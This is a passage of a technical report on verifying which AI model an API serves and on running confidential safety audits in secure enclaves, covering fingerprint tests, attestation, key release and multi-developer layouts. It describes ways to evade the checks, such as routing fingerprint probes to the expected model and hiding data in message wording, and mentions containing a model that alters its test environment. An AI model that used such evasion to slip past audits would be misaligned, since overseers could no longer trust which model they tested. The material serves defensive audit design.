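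Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. When Cai and colleagues instructed models from other companies to claim to be Meta's LLaMA, most of them did so. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned them for only the top 20 candidate tokens at each step, and Anthropic's didn't return them at all.

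More recent tests do better with text alone. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number or a colour, each model has its own favourites. The tester puts five such questions to a trusted copy of the model 1,000 times each, puts them to the suspect API 50 times each, and compares the answers. Each question yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models are the same. The test combines the five p-values as follows:

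T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and the overall p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives the most weight to the strongest evidence. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the overall p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing question is enough. For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined at different sample sizes, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Each check cost less than five US cents.

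Harmless changes can also make the test fail. It still recognised Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at least 69% of trials after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. After larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, it rejected the genuine GPT-6 Sol every time. A failed test therefore shows that something changed, but not necessarily the model.

A developer that uses another model for only some replies is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues also ask for random numbers and strings, but count the replies that look unusual for the claimed model. When 30% of replies came from another model, they detected the swap 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. This result covers only pairs of models that differed enough to tell apart in a pilot. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, because the providers in each pair had compressed or computed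 it differently.

The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) to tolerate such differences. The tester runs its own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising that copy finds each reply:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at the t-th token, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted probabilities. The tester adjusts for the overall randomness of the replies, since honest providers choose different settings, and then counts the replies with a z above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model is writing some of the text. Across 26 honest APIs, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of the replies swapped, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

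A developer that wanted to deceive an auditor would probably substitute a close relative of the real model, such as an earlier version or one with extra safety training. The most relevant of the other three settings is therefore the one in which TokenRhythm tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with some replies swapped for ones from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, as served on the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time.

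All three tests depend on a trusted reference. *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models unless the developer runs the test itself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method with the same limitation, designed to avoid questions that a provider would recognise. The test from Miao and colleagues needs only a trusted API, but in a joint audit the developer's API is the one in doubt, and an unreleased model has no other API.

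The auditor can still use fingerprints to check consistency. It could ask each model the five questions 1,000 times on the first day and 50 times on each of the remaining 19 days. For four models, that adds 39,000 requests, less than 4% of the audit's total. With the usual 5% threshold, the 76 checks (19 per model) would produce about four false alarms if no model changed, so the auditor should repeat any failed check before accusing a company. After release, the auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, ask the public models the same questions under the same settings, and compare the answers with those from the audit.

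This would catch a careless substitution, but a determined developer could evade it by recognising requests for random numbers and sending them to the expected model. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Firmer evidence requires attestation from the machine that runs the model, or cryptographic proof of which model ran.

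### Earlier tests across companies and countries

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with their internal safety tests. OpenAI (2025) accessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed system instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted attempts to bypass safety training less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two models refused less often and made more mistakes.

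Anthropic's tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly, while the other three helped more readily with misuse.

The exercise shows that two rivals can agree on access and publish unflattering results about each other and themselves. The companies tested the models separately rather than having them bargain or work together, and no independent auditor designed the tests, so this was not a joint audit in the sense used here. The lack of an independent auditor affected the comparison. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its staff had developed to trip up its own models, and it acknowledged that other models might have different weaknesses. An auditor that uses one participant's tests would have the same problem.

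National AI safety institutes have also run joint tests, but these involved several testers sharing the work. In the first test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model that they could all access. Their scores on the same school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and limited answer length. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In a joint audit, a relay that misread one company's output format could make that company's model look worse by a similar amount.

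The network's third exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, tested models as agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, participants gave one open-weight and one closed model about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. Two other models then judged the transcripts but didn't interact with the agents, and the agents didn't interact with one another.

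The judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages. The auditor of a joint test would therefore need people to check a sample of the relay's log, particularly before reporting that one company's model had deceived another's. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, which used two open models, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have caused some of the failures.

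## Running one developer's model in a secure enclave

Unlike an API, a secure enclave can hide the test questions from the developer. It can also help the auditor check which model answered them. The developer sends in its weights, the auditor sends in its questions, and neither can look inside the enclave.

### How an enclave protects and identifies its contents

A dishonest host could read the data on its machines, or run a different program from the one its customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both.

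The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor during manufacture. The processor derives a signing key from them, and the chip maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside the hardware, so a host that copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

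Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), earlier enclaves protected a single program and had too little memory for most machine learning.

Encrypted memory is no help if the program inside the enclave leaks the data itself, so the parties need to know exactly what is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. The hardware typically combines the hashes into a running value:

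m(new) = H(m(old) ‖ H(next layer))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every layer, from the firmware up to the audit program. If the host alters one line of the operating system, the value no longer matches the expected one.

The attestation is a signed report of these measurements. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, so a party can encrypt a secret that only this enclave can decrypt. The party sends a random number and checks that the report includes it, to make sure the host is not replaying an old report.

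The measurements cover the software only as it loads. If the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the parties had checked the report. The enclave's operating system therefore must not include remote login, and its programs must be able to send data out only by the agreed route.

### Matching the measurement to the source code

A correct measurement shows that the enclave is running the expected program, but the parties still have to check that the program is safe. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends letting every party read the source code.

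Reading the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles it could add something to the program. If company A compiled it alone, the auditor could not rule out an extra function that copies the test questions. If the host compiled it, A would worry that such a function could copy its weights.

The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The auditor can then read the code, compile it and compare the hash with the one in the attestation. An auditor without the staff for this can rely on outsiders to do it, since a single honest one who publishes a mismatch exposes the swap. If the build is not reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this takes more work.

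The tools that build the program also need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about enclave tools that developers had downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code before anyone measured the program.

None of this works for the processor's lowest layers, such as its microcode, because the chip makers keep them secret. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so a host cannot alter them to attack one victim. That is a fair answer to worries about the host, but the parties still have to trust the chip maker.

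### Releasing the keys

The developer encrypts its weights before they leave its own systems. It can then keep the encrypted copy in ordinary cloud storage, because the copy is useless without the key. The key sits in a key management system (KMS), a service that stores keys and uses them only under set rules. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave obtains it as follows:

1. The enclave starts, copies in the encrypted weights and opens a secure connection to the KMS.
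2. It sends the KMS an attestation containing its new public key.
3. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with those the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the KMS encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights. The host carried the messages but could not read them.

An attacker who wants the weights now has more reason to try changing the policy for releasing the key than to look for the key itself. If company A uses its cloud provider's key management service (KMS), which is the most convenient choice, someone who takes over A's administrator account can edit the policy and grant themselves access. A could instead run a KMS on its own machine, but building it securely and checking attestations correctly are both difficult.

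A could also put the KMS inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* effectively requires this at its two highest security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. This setup is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. Whichever option A chooses, it can keep the KMS offline except when an enclave needs to load the model.

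The auditor can protect its questions in the same way, with its own key and its own list of approved measurements. Each party does its own checking, so neither has to rely on the other's.

| Party | What it releases | What it should check first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and the code that runs them | The hardware is genuine and its protection is on; the measurements match the approved program; the auditor's code can return only the agreed results |
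| Auditor | Questions and any scoring code | The same hardware and measurements; the developer's code cannot store the questions or send them out; the attestation identifies the weights under test |
| Host | Nothing secret | The enclave is running the program that the parties agreed on |

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the computer's main processor. The weights and questions travel between the two, so an enclave that covered only the main processor would leave them exposed on the way.

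Some GPUs have their own enclave. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research system for running language models confidentially, combines Intel TDX with Nvidia's H100. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, so anyone who taps the connection can't read it. The user receives one attestation that covers both chips. Without it, a host could pair a genuine processor enclave with a GPU whose protection is switched off.

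A host can also attach an ordinary GPU to a processor enclave and block other programs from using the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as not completely secure, partly because data travels between the enclave and the GPU unencrypted.

### Running the test and deleting the data

Once both parties have released their keys, the enclave loads the model, runs the questions through it and sends the results to whoever the parties have named. The host cannot read the audit, though it can stop it at any point by switching off the enclave.

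While a model processes text, it stores intermediate values for the text so far in a KV cache. Earlier research cited in *OpenPcc* showed that someone with this cache can reconstruct the user's prompt, so OpenPcc wipes it before each reply leaves the machine. In an audit, the parties can also shut the enclave down after the run, which destroys the temporary memory key and makes anything left in memory unreadable. The developer should also withdraw the KMS permission, or someone could start the same enclave again and load the encrypted weights.

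### When the code is secret too

This procedure assumes that both parties can read all the code. But a developer may want to hide its inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into an answer, because that code can reveal the model's architecture. An auditor may want to hide how it scores answers. If both hide their code, each would be approving a program it could not fully read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic keep the visible program generic so that it doesn't reveal the model's architecture. The program loads and runs whatever model it receives, and the architecture arrives encrypted with the weights. The program should contain no secrets, because other parties could extract them.

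Trask and colleagues let the parties hide sections of their code. Any program is made of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that reveal no secrets. A checking tool confirms that the hidden sections use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor doesn't learn what A's hidden code does, but knows that it cannot send the questions to A's servers.

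The list is more convincing as protection for the auditor than for the developer. Hidden scoring code can leak a model without a network connection if it can write pieces of the weights into the results, so the developer also needs limits on what the results can contain.

### Attestable Audits: from preparing a model to serving it

Schnabl and colleagues use the enclave for more than the test itself. Their system has three protocols, each of which produces an attestation. The prepare and audit attestations go into a public log, and the inference attestation goes to the customer.

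| Protocol | What happens in the enclave | What the attestation links |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | Compresses the developer's model M into a smaller version, M′ | M → M′ |
| Audit | Runs the auditor's code and data on M′ | M′ + audit code and data → result R |
| Inference | Answers a customer's prompt | Model + prompt → answer, with R |

The attestations contain hashes of the model, the audit and the prompt, so they prove which items belong together without revealing them.

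In the prepare protocol, the developer checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts the model M with a key that only the enclave can recover, and uploads it. The enclave compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely, hashes both versions, and returns the compressed version, M′, to the developer in encrypted form. Developers need this step when the enclave for the audit is too small for the full model.

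In the audit protocol, the developer and the auditor check a fresh enclave and upload their material. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps malicious code in the model or the test from tampering with the measurements. The enclave releases only a single combined result.

In the inference protocol, an enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the developer's model. It stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. A customer who sends a prompt receives the answer and signed evidence that the audited model produced it. If the answer is harmful, the customer can take that evidence to a regulator.

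This is a much stronger defence against model substitution than asking for random numbers and comparing the answers. If the developer passed the audit with one model and sold another, the mismatch would show. The defence works only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves and if customers or their software check the attestations.

A weakness of the prepare protocol is that its log proves M′ came from M, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, a compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Their rates of toxic output were almost equal, at 2.4% and 2.6%. An auditor who tested only M′ would have estimated M's toxicity about right but underestimated its knowledge, and could not have told from the log which result to trust.

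### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which cannot use a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups.

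| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper says running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The second figure should be about 48 ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). The paper's figure matches the cost of the four cores without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12).

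Most of that gap comes from needing a larger machine and running a language model without a GPU, rather than from encryption. With four cores in each case, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave.

In the sampled purchasing test with four companies, company A's model would write 269,550 messages. If each were 100 tokens long, generating them in one enclave like this would take about 170 days and cost around $1,560. On the GPU, it would take a day and a half and cost $32. An auditor could rent nine enclaves and finish in 20 days, so price alone would not rule out the method for a model this small, but a leading model would need more memory than the enclave has.

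### How GPU enclaves changed the cost

The H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing, removes the largest part of this overhead. The weights cross the encrypted connection once, when the model loads. After that, the connection carries mostly prompts and answers, which are tiny by comparison. The GPU does the heavy calculation inside its own protected memory, with little extra work.

The slowdown from running a model in an enclave is less certain than the usual figure of under 5% suggests. The reports on both trials described next give that figure, but it comes from Nvidia and was not measured in either trial. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production system on GPUs to have an overhead "as small as 5×", which is a far more cautious guess. In *OpenPcc*, the system's own security steps added less than 10% to the GPU's calculation time for each request. This favours the lower figure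 but doesn't settle the matter, because it excludes the slowdown from the enclave hardware. An auditor planning a large test should time a few hundred episodes before setting the budget.

### The 2024 trial with public data

In 2024, OpenMined ran the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. The institute provided five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions.

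The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Nvidia and Microsoft checked the attestations. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the agreement between the parties. Each side kept its material on its own server, alongside an invented version in the same format. A researcher used the invented versions to write the evaluation code before it ran on anything sensitive. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code and the rules for its use. The enclave collected the model and the questions over encrypted channels, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

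The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the work. The exact share means little, because a real audit would have far more to compute and more code to review. Nothing in the trial was secret, so participants also had little reason to object.

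The trial left several problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which no developer would allow with an unreleased model. Larger models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

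### The 2026 trials with a proprietary model

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent nonprofit, tested the model first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it separately, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

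The industry group MLCommons had already helped evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that hosted the Gemini trials. But the Gemini trials were the first in which a major AI developer and an outside evaluator both put real secrets of this kind into an enclave.

AVERI took its questions from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 private prompts per language for its official test. AVERI instead used a selection from a separate reserve that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

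The model ran on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, attached to a processor with Intel TDX. Trask and colleagues set out the workflow in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only privilege this brings is the ability to switch it off.
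3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with secret sections blacked out if necessary.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

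In AVERI's test, the enclave output the model's answers instead of scores. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them, so it did not have to put secret scoring software into the enclave. But AVERI received as much text from the model as it would have through an API, so the enclave did nothing to prevent distillation.

*Double Blind Evals* reports no prompt counts, safety scores, running times or measured overhead. It shows that the two sides could complete the procedure, but not how safe Gemini was or what a larger test would require. As in 2024, the main bottleneck was human work, with legal agreements and code review taking more effort than the computing.

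The choice of model also limited the risk, because losing the secret weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have hurt Google much less than losing those of an unreleased flagship. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was about a year old, and Google had already replaced it with newer versions, including the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*.

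A developer's largest model would not have fitted on a single GPU anyway. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a one-trillion-weight model would need 25 of these GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of confidential GPUs as the next step.

### Where the 2026 set-up fell short of the design

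The design in *Double Blind Evals* depends on code that the parties can inspect and rebuild. The trial met neither condition fully. Gemini's inference code used some of Google's proprietary operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. Neither AVERI's inspection nor the approved-list check could cover all of the code. Google told AVERI about this in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

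The operating system in Confidential Space has public source code, and outsiders have validated its build process. But Google's private signing keys go into each build, so nobody else can produce an identical file and compare the hash. The trial also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help to contain a highly capable model. They suggest that if the model altered its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. Their own example of the administrator who logs in after the check casts doubt on this, because a measurement taken at the start does not detect later changes unless something in the enclave keeps measuring.

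### What attestation settles when Google owns both the model and the cloud

The usual argument for enclaves is that the host and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data. In these trials, however, Google was both the developer and the host, so the company with the most interest in the questions controlled the machines that held them.

A sound attestation would deal with much of this. If AVERI could verify Intel's and Nvidia's signatures itself and rebuild all the software, it would hardly matter who owned the building. Google's staff could unplug the machine but could not read its memory without a hardware attack. In the actual set-up, AVERI had to trust Google to report the measurements honestly, to have built the operating system from the published source, and to have put nothing harmful in the inference code, which AVERI could not read. *OpenPcc* treats it as a basic requirement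 that the company running a service should not also vouch for it.

The trials still probably protected the questions better than an API and a contract would have. Benchmarks are most likely to leak by accident, when prompts end up in a log and the log ends up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An enclave that keeps no logs prevents these accidents, even if its owner could have built one that secretly recorded the prompts. Google would have had to cheat deliberately, probably with the help of several teams, to obtain a set of safety questions for an old model. Google's incentives make that seem unlikely, but the attestation did not rule it out.

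Attestation also did not establish which model AVERI had tested. An enclave can record a hash of the weights, but this helps only if someone compares it with the hash of the model that customers use, and the seven steps do not include that comparison. The inference protocol in *Attestable Audits* would add it if Google published the audit's attestation and served its customers from enclaves.

The trials were an easy test for the developers. Google's weights never left Google's cloud, so the company did not have to decide whether it trusted an enclave on someone else's machines, as a developer in a joint audit may well have to. The 2024 trial came closer to that situation because Microsoft, which was neither the developer nor the evaluator, hosted the enclave, but nothing in that trial was secret. A trial with a secret model, secret questions and an independent host would be more informative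 than either.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype also depended on one company, because Amazon supplied both the cloud and the enclave technology. They suggest another way to reduce this dependence, by repeating the audit on several makers' hardware. If the results agree, a reader has to trust only one of the makers to believe them. However, the secrets become less safe, because the weights and questions are then in several enclaves, and a break in any one of them exposes both.

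## Bringing several developers' models into one protected facility

The enclave trials of 2024 and 2026 each involved one developer and one evaluator. In the purchasing test, companies A, B, C and D would also have to protect their models from one another while those models exchange thousands of messages. No published trial appears to have done this with closed models from rival developers, though researchers have built many of the parts separately. The main design choice is how many enclaves to use and where to put them.

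### Three layouts

The developers could run all four models and the relay between them in a single enclave, meaning one confidential virtual machine. They could instead link several enclaves through encrypted channels, giving each model its own virtual machine and GPUs and running the relay in another virtual machine. Or they could keep the enclaves at separate sites, such as each developer's own data centre, and connect them over the internet.

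| | Single enclave | Linked enclaves | Separate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that everyone must approve | Everything, including all four developers' inference code | The relay, the operating system and the limits on what each enclave can send | The same, checked at every site |
| Delay per message | Lowest, through shared memory | Low, over a local network | Perhaps a tenth of a second |
| Effect of one compromise | Could expose all four models and the test | Exposes one model and its messages, or the test and all messages but no weights | The same, but a dishonest host can reach only its own machines |
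| Who can stop the run | The host | The host | Each site's host, for the model it holds |

A single enclave requires the most trust in other companies' code. In the Gemini trial, the evaluator accepted some inference code that it could not read. Each of the four developers sharing an enclave would have to accept such code from its three rivals, and that code would run next to the developer's own weights. The developers alone would have to give 12 approvals.

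According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, parties can usually agree without unrestricted review of each other's source code, by settling on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. But NVIDIA also lists a malicious program from the model's owner among the dangers confidential computing does not prevent. Linked enclaves limit the damage because such a program can reach only its owner's weights, but it can still read every message its model receives.

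Putting all the models in one facility speeds up a joint audit very little. Suppose that an episode takes 50,000 tokens, and that each machine handles 32 conversations at once and writes 2,000 tokens per second in total. An episode then lasts about 13 minutes. If using separate sites adds a tenth of a second to each of the episode's 30 messages, the episode takes three seconds longer, an increase of about 0.4%.

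The layouts differ much more in what a successful attacker gets. In a single enclave, one flaw in the barrier between programs could expose every model. With linked enclaves, an attacker who breaks into B's enclave gets B's weights and the messages sent to B's model, while one who breaks into the relay gets the test but no weights. A flaw in the chip design could still open every machine that uses the chip. If B hosts its own enclave at a separate site and breaks into it, B learns the messages sent to its model, which it could read anyway under the API arrangement.

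A host can switch off its machines under any layout, and NVIDIA notes that an operator can also block the network or refuse to start the program. At separate sites, any of the four hosts could in these ways halt the 36 of the 60 mixed combinations that include its model.

Linked enclaves also have to check one another. In *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) propose that enclaves on different hosts agree on encryption keys only after each has verified the other's attestation. A network filter inside each virtual machine then handles the traffic, and the attestation covers this filter too.

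*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists attestation across chains of agents as an open problem, because evidence about one enclave does not automatically cover the rest of the chain. A joint audit can avoid most of this problem by fixing the participants beforehand. The four developers and the auditor can then each check all five enclaves, which takes 25 checks. The problem returns if agents can call in more agents during the test.

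Linked enclaves at one independent host are probably the best starting point. Separate sites are a reasonable fallback if the developers can't agree on a host.

### Omega: many agents in one virtual machine

Omega is the closest existing system to the single-enclave layout. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed it to run agents from different providers on a cloud that none of them trusts. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100. AMD's technology allows several privilege levels within one virtual machine, and Omega has three:

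- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small monitor that measures the software as it starts and controls which memory the other levels can access.
- Level 1 runs the agents, manages the connection to the GPU and checks messages and tool calls against rules that the parties set.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the models, which have no direct access to the network.

The hardware prevents programs at level 2 from reading the memory of the levels above. But the agents and models all run at level 2, and their separation from each other depends on memory tables that the level 1 software sets up. In a joint audit, company A's weights and company B's inference code would both be at level 2, so a bug in the level 1 software could let B's code read A's weights. Bodea and colleagues' list of attacks includes an agent stealing a model, but not one model owner stealing another owner's model.

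Omega uses differential attestation because attesting the whole system for every request would be slow. It measures the hardware and platform once and reuses the result, so each later report adds only the measurements of what is new. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and an agent's code 1.6 seconds, while an input and its answer took about 0.2 seconds. Such a report could show company A which versions of its rivals' models were used in an episode, without revealing their weights.

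Bodea and colleagues also used an automated proof tool to verify that if a user of the protocol accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega system running the stated components. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

The tests used the small model Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. Messages between agents were three to seven times as fast as messages between separate virtual machines or containers. But the prototype lacked the privilege levels and the measured start-up that Omega's security depends on. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The slowdown is therefore probably small, but nobody has tested the isolation in the complete system.

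Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing). It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after it passes the check. Excluding side channels is a particular problem for a joint audit in a single enclave, because rivals' programs would run on the same processors.

### Two-Way Confidential VMs: agreeing on data flows in advance

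An ordinary confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host, but the parties whose programs run inside it have to trust one another. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for parties that don't. They first write a Commitment Manifest, a file that lists the participants, their programs and data, the permitted channels between programs, and who receives each output. A control program in the enclave locks the manifest and signs it with a key that the attestation covers. After that, nobody can change the manifest without resetting the whole system.

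Each party's program runs in a WebAssembly sandbox, a restricted environment first developed for web browsers. The control program rejects any program that requests access the manifest does not allow. For the purchasing test, the manifest could let each model exchange messages only with the relay and let only the auditor collect the scores.

Thijsman and colleagues contrast a locked manifest with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where participants can change the rules by vote. In a joint audit, three developers might outvote the fourth. A locked manifest prevents this, but fixing a mistake in it requires a full restart.

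The manifest controls who can send data to whom, but not what the data contains. If B's model is allowed to send offers to A's, B's code could hide information in the wording of an offer. Thijsman and colleagues suggest adding programs that filter the outputs, but have not built them.

Their tests used ordinary processors and no language models. The full system slowed a matrix calculation by 6% and roughly halved the speed of database lookups. A program that recognises handwritten digits took 14% longer than normal. It took more than twice as long as a version compiled for maximum speed, because WebAssembly does not allow some of that version's optimisations. The prototype also left out encrypted connections and did not verify participants' identities. A developer's GPU software would probably need extensive changes to run in such a sandbox. With linked enclaves, the developers could keep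 the locked manifest and replace the sandboxes with separate virtual machines.

### Cove: building audits from reusable steps

Researchers have usually designed a new protocol for each kind of confidential audit. *Cove*, published in 2026, instead treats attested computations as building blocks that the parties can combine into longer audits. For the purchasing test, one block might confirm each model's identity, another run the negotiations and a third score them. The parties could replace the scoring block without redesigning the rest. *Cove*'s examples include confidential benchmarks and a two-sided check of capabilities.

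The working demonstration covered only a confidential benchmark. It ran on Intel TDX through Phala's *dstack*, software that checks a machine and its program before releasing keys. Every party to an audit run this way would have to trust dstack as well as the hardware.

An outside security review, zkSecurity's *phala dstack*, found that the firmware build trusted software that the host controls. It also found that the production system still contained a helper program that lets a host send commands into a virtual machine. Phala may have since corrected both problems. The reviewers did not examine several related parts and recommended further audits.

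None of these three systems has run closed models from rival developers. Forough and colleagues similarly find no established framework in the field for combining the hardware parts into a secure system for working agents, though they consider several of the parts mature enough for limited uses.

### A joint session from approval to deletion

The following procedure combines the steps of the Gemini trials with a locked manifest and linked enclaves.

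1. The four developers and the auditor agree on a manifest. It identifies each model and program by its hash and sets out the permitted channels, each party's share of the results, and the rules for withdrawing and deleting data.
2. The host starts five enclaves, one for each model and one for the relay, and each enclave locks the same manifest.
3. The parties rehearse with open-weight models and invented prompts to find faults before anyone supplies a secret. The host then restarts the enclaves.
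4. Each party sends every enclave a fresh random number and checks the attestation and manifest that come back.
5. All five parties sign their approval. Nobody releases a key before the last signature arrives, so a refusal at this stage exposes nothing.
6. Each developer's KMS sends the key for its weights to its own enclave, and the auditor's sends the key for the test to the relay.
7. The relay runs the episodes and stores an encrypted log. No party receives interim results.
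8. The relay sends each party its agreed results, and the enclaves shut down, which destroys their memory keys. Each developer then destroys the key that it used to encrypt its weights.

Each developer should create that key for this session alone. Once the developer destroys the key, any encrypted copy on the host's disks is unreadable, so the developer doesn't have to trust the host to delete anything. The log needs a separate rule because it contains every company's messages, but the auditor may want to keep it in case of a dispute. The manifest could set a date on which the auditor must destroy the log's key.

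The parties also need a way to limit the work lost if a long test is interrupted. If a 2cVM session fails partway, it produces no output and the parties have to start again, so a power cut on the 12th day would waste 12 days of work. They could divide the test into daily sessions of about 13,800 episodes under the same manifest. The relay would encrypt each day's results with a key that only the same relay code could obtain, so a failure would lose at most one day of work.

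### When a developer withdraws or updates its model

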